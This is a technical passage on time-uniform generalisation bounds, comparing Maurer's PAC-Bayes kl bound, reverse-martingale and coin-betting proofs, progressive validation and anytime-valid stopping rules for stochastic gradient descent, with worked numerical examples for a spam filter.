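kl(E_ρ[r_t(h)], E_ρ[R(h)]) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√t/δ))/t for all ρ at once.

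Alquier's risk bound is the largest risk that satisfies the inequality. For one filter picked from 1,000 with a uniform prior, t = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.0141. If the filter made 100 errors, its risk is at most 15.8%. Hoeffding's version gives 17.0% at its best λ, and the exact exponential moment with λ = 0.45 gives 14.7%. The kl bound is about one percentage point looser than the exact moment with the best λ, but the learner does not have to choose λ.

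An older version of the bound had ln(2t/δ) in the numerator and t − 1 in the denominator. Maurer's version lowers the failure probability for the same limit by a factor of more than √t. At 10,000 examples, a limit that the older version guaranteed with 99% confidence is one that Maurer's version guarantees with more than 99.99%.

### The mean of exp(t·kl)

The proof depends on the mean of exp(t·kl(r_t, R)) for a single fixed hypothesis. With 0/1 loss and s errors among t examples,

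exp(t·kl(s/t, R)) = (s/t)^s (1 − s/t)^(t−s) / (R^s (1 − R)^(t−s)),

where 0^0 = 1. The probability of s errors is C(t, s) R^s (1 − R)^(t−s), with C(t, s) the binomial coefficient. Multiplying the two cancels the risk, so the mean is the same for every hypothesis with a risk strictly between 0 and 1:

A(t) = Σ_s C(t, s) (s/t)^s (1 − s/t)^(t−s).

For t = 1 both terms are 1 and the mean is 2. For t = 2 it is 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5, and for t = 3 it is 1 + 4/9 + 4/9 + 1 = 2.89. It grows like √(πt/2), with π = 3.14…, and reaches 40.3 at t = 1,000. Maurer proves that it lies between √t and 2√t for t ≥ 8. For other losses between 0 and 1 the mean is at most A(t), because exp(t·kl) is convex in the losses, so replacing each loss by a coin flip with the same mean cannot lower the average of exp(t·kl).

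The Donsker–Varadhan formula then extends the moment to all posteriors, and Markov's inequality gives the bound. Maurer also shows that this proof cannot avoid a factor of order √t. If a posterior weights each hypothesis h in proportion to π(h)·exp(t·kl(r_t(h), R(h))), the proof applies Markov's inequality to a quantity whose mean is at least √t.

### Why a mean of 1 at every sample size is not enough

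Dividing exp(t·kl) by A(t) gives a process with mean 1 at every fixed t. That is enough for Markov's inequality, but Ville's inequality also requires the process to be a supermartingale. For example, let Y_1, Y_2, … be independent variables that equal 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. Each has mean 1, but with probability 1 some Y_t reaches 20.

The normalised process exp(t·kl)/A(t) is not a supermartingale either. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so the filter's risk is 1/2, and it has made one error in two messages. Its empirical risk is also 1/2, so exp(t·kl) = 1 and the normalised value is 1/2.5 = 0.400. After the third message the empirical risk is 1/3 or 2/3. In both cases exp(t·kl) is 32/27, or about 1.185, and the normalised value is 1.185/2.889, or about 0.410. The process is therefore certain to rise at this step, but the expected next value of a supermartingale, given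 its past, cannot exceed its current value.

This happens because t·kl is already a supremum over λ. For 0/1 loss, each λ corresponds to an error rate q and gives the exact martingale used earlier, a product of q/R for every error and (1 − q)/(1 − R) for every correct answer. The product is largest when q is the observed error rate r_t, where it equals exp(t·kl(r_t, R)). This q changes with the data, as the best λ did for the ±1 walk. After one message it is 1 or 0, so the product is 1/R with probability R and 1/(1 − R) with probability 1 − R. Each case contributes 1 to the mean, which is therefore 2.

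### A slightly larger divisor

The normalised process fails to be a supermartingale because A(t) grows too slowly from one message to the next. Between the second and third messages, A(t) grows by a factor of 1.156, while exp(t·kl) in the example grows by a factor of 1.185. Maurer's divisor 2√t grows by a factor of √(3/2) ≈ 1.225 over the same step, and it grows fast enough at every step.

To prove this, let s be the total loss so far and define g(x) = (x + 1)^(x+1)/x^x, with g(0) = 1. An error multiplies exp(t·kl) by g(s)/(R·g(t)), and a correct answer multiplies it by g(t − s)/((1 − R)·g(t)). The expected factor is therefore

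(g(s) + g(t − s))/g(t),

and the risk cancels again. By convexity, the expected factor for other losses between 0 and 1 is at most this. Now ln g(x) equals 1 plus the average of ln u over the interval from x to x + 1. The logarithm is concave, so that average is at most its value at the midpoint and at least the average of its values at the endpoints:

e√(x(x + 1)) ≤ g(x) ≤ e(x + ½).

The numerator of the expected factor is thus at most e(t + 1) and the denominator at least e√(t(t + 1)), so the factor is at most √((t + 1)/t). The divisor 2√t grows by a factor of exactly √((t + 1)/t) from t to t + 1, so exp(t·kl(r_t, R))/(2√t) is a supermartingale from t = 1 onwards. Its mean at t = 1 is at most 1.

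The master theorem applies to this process. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[kl(r_t(h), R(h))] ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√t/δ))/t for all t ≥ 1 and all ρ at once.

Since kl is convex, kl(E_ρ[r_t], E_ρ[R]) is at most the left-hand side. Maurer's bound therefore holds unchanged at all sample sizes simultaneously, including those below 8. The argument requires only that the expected loss given the past is always R(h), so the examples need not be independent.

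A learner that used the exact mean A(t) at all sample sizes would also weaken its guarantee only slightly. The ratio 2√t/A(t) stays below 1.6, so the failure probability would be at most 1.6δ, or 8% when δ is 5%.

### Reading the data backwards

Chugg and colleagues prove a time-uniform kl bound with a different method that works for any convex function of the empirical risk. They note that such a function does not split into one term per example, which makes it hard to compare its exponential at time t with the value one step earlier, so they analyse the process backwards in time.

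A reverse filtration is a record that shrinks as t grows. In the one they use, the record at time t contains every example after t in order, and the first t examples without their order. Suppose the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Given the record at time t + 1, each of the first t + 1 examples is then equally likely to have come last. Averaging the empirical risk over the t + 1 ways of leaving one out gives r_{t+1}(h), so

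E[r_t(h) | record at t + 1] = r_{t+1}(h).

This makes the empirical risk r_t a reverse martingale. By Jensen's inequality, E[φ(r_t) | record at t + 1] ≥ φ(r_{t+1}) for any convex function φ, so φ(r_t) is a reverse submartingale and its mean never increases with t. Manole and Ramdas prove in *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) that every convex functional of the empirical distribution is also a reverse submartingale.

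Reverse submartingales have their own version of Ville's inequality. If Y_t is nonnegative, then for every n and u > 0

P(Y_t ≥ u for some t ≥ n) ≤ E[Y_n]/u.

The process is an ordinary submartingale when read backwards from some late time N down to n. Doob's maximal inequality therefore bounds the chance that it reaches u between those times by E[Y_n]/u, since Y_n is the last value read. Letting N go to infinity gives the result.

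The process exp(t·kl(r_t, R)) is not a reverse submartingale, since its mean grows with t. With a fixed multiplier n, however, exp(n·kl(r_t, R)) is convex in r_t and qualifies. At t = n its mean is at most A(n). The reverse inequality and an average over the prior then give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[kl(r_t(h), R(h))] ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(A(n)/δ))/n for all t ≥ n and all ρ at once.

This bound is as tight as the fixed-time bound at t = n, but it does not improve after n. Freedman's flat bound holds only up to a limit fixed in advance.

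To get a bound that shrinks, Chugg and colleagues stitch together epochs that start at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divide δ among them. The limit on kl at time t has t̄, the largest power of 2 up to t, as its denominator, and its numerator gains a term of about 2 ln ln(2t) + 1.3. At t = 1,000 the denominator is 512, and the limit is 0.037, 2.6 times Maurer's 0.0141.

Shorter epochs reduce the lag but increase the extra term. If epochs grow by 30% instead of doubling, the limit at t = 1,000 falls to 0.023. Chugg and colleagues write that they would have preferred a bound with t in place of t̄ but could not prove one. They were working with convex functions in general. For kl, the supermartingale above gives such a bound.

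The reverse method requires exchangeable data and a loss function that does not change over time, because it discards the order of the examples. Emails drawn without replacement from a fixed archive are exchangeable, but a stream in which spammers gradually change their wording is not. The kl version also needs independent draws, since the formula for A(n) assumes them. The method's advantage is that it applies to many quantities. For example, the unbiased sample variance is a reverse martingale, which Chugg and colleagues use to bound how far the average true variance exceeds the average sample variance at all sample sizes.

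### Betting on the losses

The other route uses the wealth of a gambler, as Ville did in 1939. Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, set up one imaginary game for each hypothesis. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next loss will be above or below the risk R(h). Betting a signed fraction β of the current wealth multiplies it by

1 + β(ℓ(h, Z) − R(h)), with −1/(1 − R(h)) ≤ β ≤ 1/R(h).

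The limits on β keep the wealth from going negative. The factor has mean 1 given the past, so the wealth is a nonnegative martingale even if the gambler changes β after each example. Playing this game would require knowing R(h), but the proof needs only a strategy whose wealth we can bound.

For 0/1 loss, setting β = (q − R)/(R(1 − R)) gives the factors q/R and (1 − q)/(1 − R) from the likelihood ratio above. A constant bet is therefore another way to write an error rate q or a scale λ. Let W*_t(h) be the wealth from the best constant bet in hindsight. Orabona and Jun (2021), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, prove that

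ln W*_t(h) ≥ t·kl(r_t(h), R(h)),

with equality when every loss is 0 or 1. W*_t is a supremum and not a martingale. At one point Jang and colleagues describe their proof as showing that the exponential of the optimal log-wealth is a martingale, but after one message with 0/1 loss its mean is already 2. What their proof actually uses is the wealth of a strategy that averages over constant bets.

Thomas Cover and Erik Ordentlich devised that strategy in 1996 for dividing money between two stocks. It gives error rate q the density 1/(π√(q(1 − q))), where π is again the number. After s errors in t messages, the ratio of the best wealth to the average wealth is

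π (s/t)^s (1 − s/t)^(t−s) Γ(t + 1) / (Γ(s + ½) Γ(t − s + ½)),

where Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(t + 1) = t!. The ratio is largest when the messages are all errors or all correct. Since Γ(½) = √π, its largest value is

c_t = √π Γ(t + 1)/Γ(t + ½).

Orabona and Jun show that the same limit, c_t, holds for all losses between 0 and 1, in any order. It is 2 at t = 1, about 1.77√t for large t, and never more than 2√t. This ratio is the strategy's regret, the factor lost by not knowing the best bet in advance. In information theory, Yuri Shtarkov calculated in 1987 the lowest possible regret for coin flips when the number of rounds is known, and it equals A(t). At t = 1,000, A(t) is 40.3 and c_t is 56.1.

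The average wealth is a martingale, so the master theorem applies to it. Replacing the average wealth with W*_t/c_t, which is never larger, gives the theorem of Jang and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[ln W*_t(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(c_t/δ) for all t and all ρ at once,

where π in the divergence is the prior. Chugg and colleagues restate this result with π Γ(t + 1)/Γ(t + ½), which has the number π where both original papers have √π. Their version is valid but looser.

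Since ln W*_t is at least t·kl, the theorem gives a kl bound with c_t in place of Maurer's 2√t. For 0/1 loss, the learner can get a slightly tighter bound by using the exact ratio for each filter's error count. For 100 errors in 1,000 messages, this ratio is 39.7, below the fixed-time mean of 40.3.

The table gives the resulting limits on kl for one filter picked from 1,000, with a uniform prior and δ = 5%. The last column is the upper limit on the filter's risk if it made 100 errors in 1,000 messages.

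| Bound | Valid at | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 | Risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mean A(t) | one t | 0.125 | 0.0136 | 0.00147 | 15.7% |
| Maurer's 2√t | all t | 0.129 | 0.0141 | 0.00152 | 15.8% |
| Reverse, n = 1,000 | t ≥ 1,000 | | 0.0136 | 0.0136 | 15.7% |
| Reverse, stitched | all t | 0.269 | 0.037 | 0.00255 | 20.1% |
| Betting, c_t | all t | 0.128 | 0.0139 | 0.00151 | 15.7% |
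| Betting, exact ratio at 10% errors | all t | 0.124 | 0.0136 | 0.00147 | 15.7% |

At t = 1,000, the betting limit with √π is below Maurer's, but replacing √π with π would raise it to 0.0145, which is above Maurer's.

### Losses between 0 and 1

For losses other than 0 and 1, ln W*_t can be much larger than t·kl, because kl uses only the average loss, while the gambler's wealth depends on every loss. If the losses hardly vary, the gambler can bet heavily against a wrong value for the risk, so the wealth grows quickly and the learner can rule out that value sooner.

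Jang and colleagues turn this into a bound that depends on the sample variance V of the losses. Write C for KL(ρ‖π) + ln(c_t/δ). Then the margin is at most

√(2CV)/(√t − 2C/√t) + 2C/(t − 2C), if 2C < t.

For one hypothesis picked from 1,000 after 1,000 examples, C is 13.9. If the average loss is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the margin is 4.6 points, compared with 8.3 from the kl bound. The proof covers this case but not posteriors that spread over several hypotheses, because it replaces the average squared gap between risk and empirical risk with the square of the average gap in a term with a negative sign. The average squared gap is larger, so the replacement raises an expression that the proof needs to bound from below.

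The learner can also use the theorem without simplifying it, by finding the assignment of risks to hypotheses that has the largest average under ρ and still satisfies the inequality. Jang and colleagues show that this is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve for a finite list of hypotheses. For an infinite family, they draw several groups of hypotheses from ρ and solve the problem for each group, which raises the failure probability. Unlike for the bounds with a fixed λ, there is no known formula for the posterior that minimises this bound, and the Gibbs posterior may not be the best choice.

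### The experiments

Jang and colleagues tested their bound on synthetic data. In the first experiment, X is a fair coin flip, the hypothesis θ is 0 or 1, and the loss is Xθ. The probability that θ = 1 is 0.8 under the prior and 0.9 under the posterior. In the second, X is standard normal, θ takes one of seven values between −0.75 and 0.75, and the loss is (erf(Xθ) + 1)/2, where erf is the error function, so the loss can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The prior and posterior are rescaled binomial distributions with six trials and success probabilities 0.7 and 0.8, respectively.

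The experiments used sample sizes from 2 to 32,768, doubling each time, with 20 repetitions at each. They compared the betting bound with Maurer's bound, a version of McAllester's bound, a bound by London and Sandler, and a variance-based bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin. A fifth method kept the optimisation but replaced ln W*_t with t·kl, to separate the two sources of improvement. The betting intervals were consistently narrower than those of the four published bounds, even though the betting guarantee holds for all sample sizes at once and the others hold for only one. With coin-flip losses, the fifth method coincided with the betting bound, as it must by Orabona and Jun's equality. With the losses in the second experiment, it was wider than the betting bound and close to Maurer's.

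The paper plots the interval widths without giving the numbers, but its first experiment is simple enough to recalculate. With 1,024 samples, half of them equal to 1, and δ = 5%, the betting interval for the average risk is 11.1 percentage points wide and Maurer's is 11.8. The betting interval is about 6% narrower, mostly because kl is applied to each hypothesis before averaging.

A third experiment used a continuous θ with a standard normal prior and a narrower normal posterior. With 32 samples, the betting interval was narrower than Maurer's once each of four groups contained enough draws of θ. With 256 draws per group, it was narrower at all four sample sizes from 2 to 16.

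None of these experiments involved learning, since the posteriors were fixed in advance. Their divergences from the priors were 0.04 and 0.15 in the first two experiments and below 1 in the third. The comparisons therefore concern the logarithmic terms and the treatment of variance. If a learner picks one filter from 1,000, the divergence is 6.9 in every bound and makes up about half of the numerator.

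Jang and colleagues also stress that their intervals often exclude some values after a single example. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, Orabona and Jun prove that the interval is never wider than 1 − δ/2, or 97.5 percentage points at δ = 5%. Hoeffding's margin for one example is 122 points, so it excludes no values. For a filter picked from 1,000, one correct answer shows only that its risk is at most 99.9975%.

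### A different price for moving the posterior

*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) also uses the gambler's wealth, but replaces the KL divergence with one that depends on both how much weight moves and how far. Up to logarithmic factors, this divergence is at most √(KL·TV) + TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and π give to the same set of hypotheses. Since TV is at most 1, the new divergence is at most of order √KL.

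The bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues improves on Maurer's when a small share of the posterior moves very far from the prior. Suppose the learner keeps 99.9% of its weight on a filter that the prior strongly favoured and puts 0.1% on one with prior weight 0.001·e^(−1,000,000). The divergence KL(ρ‖π) is 1,000. After 1,000 messages, Maurer's bound, simplified with Pinsker's inequality, kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives a margin of 71 percentage points, while the other bound gives 18. The large KL term is unreasonable here because a filter with 0.1% of the weight can change the average risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

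A learner that puts all its weight on one of 1,000 filters gains nothing from the new divergence, because TV is then 0.999. The bound's constants also make it much looser than Maurer's in this case, with a margin of 51 points compared with 8.4.

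## Testing each hypothesis on the next example

The bounds so far use a union bound or a KL term to correct for the learner choosing its hypothesis with the same examples used to estimate its error. The learner can avoid this correction by testing each hypothesis only on an example it has not yet used. It fits a hypothesis to the first i − 1 examples, tests it on example i, adds that example to its training data and repeats.

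### A martingale for any learning algorithm

Let h_{i−1} be the hypothesis that the learner fits to the first i − 1 examples, with h_0 as its starting point. Define

N_t = Σ_{i≤t} (R(h_{i−1}) − ℓ(h_{i−1}, Z_i)).

The first i − 1 examples determine h_{i−1}, and Z_i is independent of them, so E[ℓ(h_{i−1}, Z_i) | F_{i−1}] = R(h_{i−1}). Each term of N_t therefore has mean zero given the past, so N_t is a martingale for any learning algorithm. If the algorithm makes random choices, we include them in F_{i−1}, and the proof still works as long as Z_i is still independent of F_{i−1}.

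For losses between 0 and 1, each term lies in an interval of length 1 whose endpoints the past determines. Hence exp(λN_t − λ²t/8) is a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/t) Σ_{i≤t} R(h_{i−1}) ≤ (1/t) Σ_{i≤t} ℓ(h_{i−1}, Z_i) + ln(1/δ)/(λt) + λ/8 for all t at once.

The left side is the average risk along the learner's path, and the first term on the right is its next-example error. With λ tuned for 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin after 1,000 examples is 3.9 percentage points, the same as for one filter fixed in advance. The margin does not depend on how many hypotheses the learner could have chosen.

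The memorising filter is no longer a problem, because its next-example error on new coin-flip messages is near 50%, even though its error on the stored messages is 0.

The tighter bounds for low risk also apply to next-example tests, so 100 errors in 1,000 tests give an upper bound of 12.5% on the average risk, the same as for a fixed filter. If the source of the examples drifts, the bound applies only to the average expected loss over past steps, not to future messages.

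### Progressive validation and online-to-batch conversion

In 1989 Littlestone used a separate validation set to test every hypothesis produced by an online algorithm, which learns from one example at a time. A decade later, Blum, Kalai and Langford introduced progressive validation in *Beating the Hold-Out*. This method tests the current hypothesis on each new example, then adds that example to the training set. They proved that Hoeffding's bound holds just as it would for one fixed hypothesis tested on a hold-out set of the same size. Their proof multiplies exponential moments one example at a time, so Ville's inequality extends it to all sample sizes at once.

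They also proved that the progressive estimate has no more variance than a fresh test of the same size in which the learner picks one of its hypotheses at random for each example. For instance, if half the hypotheses have risk 0 and half have risk 50%, the variance per example is 0.125 for progressive validation and 0.188 for the fresh test.

Their experiment used artificial data with 1,000 true-or-false features, one of which always equals the label. The algorithm discards every feature that has disagreed with a label and takes a majority vote of the rest. Each example removes about half the remaining wrong features, so the error stays near 50% until the algorithm has seen about ten examples and then drops quickly. Progressive validation with 15 examples, five of them for initial training, gave a better hypothesis and a more accurate error estimate than a hold-out test with 19 examples,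 nine of them for training. This problem favours progressive validation because a few extra training examples make an unusually large difference.

In *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile used the same martingale to turn guarantees for online algorithms into risk bounds, which is called online-to-batch conversion. Many online algorithms have a bound on their total loss that holds for every sequence of examples, without probabilistic assumptions. For example, the Perceptron, which learns a linear classifier, makes at most 1/γ² mistakes if the inputs have length at most 1 and some linear classifier through the origin separates the two classes with margin γ. At γ = 0.1 that is 100 mistakes, so after 10,000 examples its next-example error is at most 1%. With 95% probability, the average risk of its hypotheses is at most 2.2%.

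Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile's margin of error is twice as wide as necessary. They apply Azuma's inequality to increments between −1 and 1, which gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points at 1,000 examples. Each increment lies in an interval of length 1, so the margin can be reduced to 3.9 points. In the journal version (2004), they add that the linear classifiers found in this way achieve the best trade-off between the size of the classification margin and hinge loss, a convex substitute for 0/1 loss.

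### Which predictor the bound covers

The bound applies directly to a learner that draws one of h_0, …, h_{t−1} at random for each prediction, as Blum and colleagues propose. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the bound also covers a learner that predicts the average of the hypotheses' predictions, because by Jensen's inequality its risk is at most their average risk. The 0/1 loss is not convex, but a majority vote of the hypotheses errs only on messages that at least half of them get wrong, so its risk is at most twice their average risk.

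The bound does not cover the last hypothesis, h_t, because it has not been tested on any example. If the first 1,000 filters each have a risk of 1% and the thousandth message makes the learner produce a useless filter, the bound stays the same. Even a tested filter has little effect on the average risk, since raising the risk of h_999 from 0 to 100% adds only 0.1 percentage points.

More often, the last hypothesis has a lower risk than the average over all the hypotheses. If the risk of h_i exceeds the best achievable risk by 1/√i, the excess after 1,000 examples is 3.2 points for the last hypothesis and 6.2 for the average. A learner can leave out the early hypotheses by starting the tests later, as Blum and colleagues do with their initial training set. Starting after 200 of 1,000 messages raises the margin only from 3.9 to 4.3 points. The learner has to fix the starting point in advance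 or divide δ among several starting points.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues certify a single hypothesis without a convex loss by scoring each h_i on all the examples after i. They add a penalty that grows as the number of those examples shrinks, and choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. At 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the terms in their proof bound the chosen hypothesis's risk at about 41 percentage points above the next-example error of the whole run. The learner can usually state a tighter bound afterwards if each h_i has its own line, starting after example i, with failure probability δ/((i + 1)(i + 2)). If the learner picks h_500 and its line is tuned to 500 tests, the margin is 12.4 points at 1,000 examples.

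With a convex loss, the learner can also let λ change from one example to the next. Chugg and colleagues vary λ this way to make the width of a confidence sequence shrink to zero. The bound is again on a weighted average, but the weights now define a predictor the learner can use. With λ_i proportional to 1/√i, the margin for the weighted average shrinks like ln t/√t.

### Stopping rules for stochastic gradient descent

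Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a learner of this kind if it uses each example once. Let f(x) be the risk of a model with parameters x, and let x* minimise f. At step t, SGD computes the gradient g_t of the loss on a new example, moves from x_t to x_t − η_t g_t, and returns to the nearest permitted point if it has left the permitted set. The past determines x_t, so g_t equals the true gradient ∇f(x_t) on average over the new example.

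*Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* uses this to bound how far the risk is from its minimum. For its computable bound it assumes that

- f is convex, and the permitted set is closed and convex with a known diameter D;
- the past determines each step size η_t;
- given the past, g_t has mean ∇f(x_t), and its error in every direction is sub-Gaussian with a known parameter σ.

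Write d_t for the distance from x_t to x*. Returning to the permitted set cannot increase this distance, and convexity gives f(x_t) − f(x*) ≤ ⟨∇f(x_t), x_t − x*⟩. Together these yield

2η_t(f(x_t) − f(x*)) ≤ d_t² − d_{t+1}² + η_t²‖g_t‖² + q_t, where q_t = −2η_t⟨x_t − x*, g_t − ∇f(x_t)⟩.

Given the past, q_t has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with parameter at most 2η_tσD. When we sum over the steps, the distances cancel except for the first and last. The sum Q_t of the q_s remains, and exp(λQ_t − 2λ²σ²D² Σ η_s²) is a supermartingale for every λ. The paper averages these supermartingales over the scales λ = e^(−k/2), k = 0, 1, 2, …, with weights proportional to 1/(k + 1)². With S_t = Σ η_s and v_t the larger of σ²D² Σ η_s² and 2 ln(2/δ) + 2, the result is

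U_t = [7√(v_t (ln(2/δ) + ln ln(e + v_t))) + D² + Σ η_s²‖g_s‖²] / (2S_t).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the average of x_1, …, x_t with weights η_s exceeds the minimum by at most U_t for all t at once. The learner stops when U_t first falls to a tolerance ε or below, so the probability that it stops with an average whose risk exceeds the minimum by more than ε is at most δ.

For bounded gradients and steps η_0/√t, the rule stops with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is of order ε^(−2) ln²(1/ε). With steps η_0/t, S_t grows only like ln t, so the paper's bound on the stopping time is exponential in 1/ε. The factor 1/S_t is unavoidable because the excess risk of the first step stays in the weighted sum, even when the gradients have no noise.

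The paper reports no experiments, but a worked case gives a rough idea of what the method requires. Let D = σ = 1, let every g_t have length 1, and take η_t = 1/√t, δ = 5% and ε = 0.01.

| Method | Steps until the limit is 0.01 |
|---|---|
| The paper's rule | 3.7 million |
| Same steps, half-normal mixture with β = 0.1 | 0.82 million |
| Constant steps, horizon fixed in advance | 0.12 million |

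Much of the run length comes from the constant 7, which the half-normal mixture avoids. The observed gradients do little to shorten the run because they enter only through the last sum. Even if they were all zero, the paper's rule would need 2.3 million steps. The minimum value of v_t also keeps the first term at 46 or more when δ = 5%, however small the noise. Measuring the parameters in units ten times smaller, with step sizes adjusted to match, divides the effect of this minimum by 100.

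For nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, the paper instead bounds the smallest squared gradient length along the path. This bound assumes a known limit on how fast the gradient changes. A small gradient also does not imply a low risk.

### The last step of gradient descent

The last set of parameters becomes accessible when f is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic with a known constant μ. The recursion for the distance then becomes

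d_{t+1}² ≤ (1 − 2μη_t)d_t² + q_t + η_t²‖g_t‖².

The factor 1 − 2μη_t shrinks old errors at every step, whereas the weighted average keeps them. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (Aolaritei, Lévy and colleagues, 2026) uses this shrinkage to bound d_{t+1}² at all times from the observed run. If every gradient has norm at most G and η_t = 1/(μt), the bound is at most of order G²(ln(1/δ) + ln ln t)/(μ²t).

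A second version replaces G² with the squared lengths of the observed gradients and adds a correction that shrinks faster. In the reported experiments, its limits were generally a tenth as large as those of the first version. The resulting rules stopped after several orders of magnitude fewer steps than horizons calculated in advance from standard fixed-time bounds. Those horizons allow for the worst problem the assumptions permit, so part of the saving comes from how loose they are on an ordinary run. The learner still has to know μ and G.

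Some algorithms have no convenient exponential supermartingale. Oja's algorithm, which finds the direction of greatest variance in a data stream, updates its estimate by multiplying matrices, and these products do not split into a sum of increments. In *Time-uniform concentration bounds for iterative algorithms*, Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar (2025) work directly from a recursion like the one above. They show that if the noise is bounded and the error starts out small enough with high probability, the error stays below a limit of order (ln ln t)/t at all later times, and that this rate is the best possible under their conditions. Their results cover Oja's algorithm and the last step of SGD.

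### Choosing between next-example tests and PAC-Bayes

The table compares margins at 1,000 messages and δ = 5%. All of these bounds hold at every sample size.

| Bound | Margin in points | Risk that it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Next-example tests, single line | 3.9 | average of h_0, …, h_999 |
| Next-example tests, half-normal mixture | 4.4 | average of h_0, …, h_999 |
| PAC-Bayes, one filter from 1,000, single line | 7.0 | the chosen filter |
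| PAC-Bayes, one filter from 1,000, normal mixture | 7.7 | the chosen filter |
| PAC-Bayes, one of 2^1000 memorising filters, single line | 59 | the chosen filter |

The margins apply to different error rates, so the smallest margin does not always give the smallest limit. Suppose one filter out of 1,000 has a risk of 5%, the others guess, and the learner always uses the filter with the fewest errors so far. The learner finds the good filter after about a dozen messages, making about six extra errors. Its next-example error is then typically 5.6%, and the limit on its average risk is 9.5%. The PAC-Bayes line gives a limit of about 12.0% on the chosen filter's risk. Next-example tests do better here because the learner settles on the good filter quickly. They also suit large model families with no good prior, and streams that the learner reads once.

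PAC-Bayes bounds are preferable when the learner needs a guarantee for its final distribution over hypotheses, when a good prior keeps the divergence small, or when it learns slowly and its early hypotheses are poor. They also let the learner reuse examples, since they hold for every posterior, no matter how many passes over the data produced it.

Next-example tests fail on a second pass through the data, because the learner has already used the example that tests its hypothesis. The memorising filter errs on half of 1,000 coin-flip messages in the first pass and on none in the second, so the sum of deviations rises by 1/2 at every step of that pass, or 500 in total. SGD has the same problem. If it draws examples at random with replacement from a fixed dataset, its gradients are unbiased for the average loss on that dataset, so the stopping rule limits the excess training loss instead of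 the excess risk. If it shuffles the dataset and works through it, even that guarantee fails, because the earlier examples in a pass determine the last one.

A learner that needs several passes over the data can still use next-example tests if it retrains from scratch on the examples it has already tested. With ten passes each time, retraining after every one of 1,000 messages takes about 5 million gradient steps, compared with 10,000 for training once on all the data. Retraining after every 100 messages takes only 45,000. The filter stays fixed between retrainings, so N_t remains a martingale and the margin is still 3.9 points.
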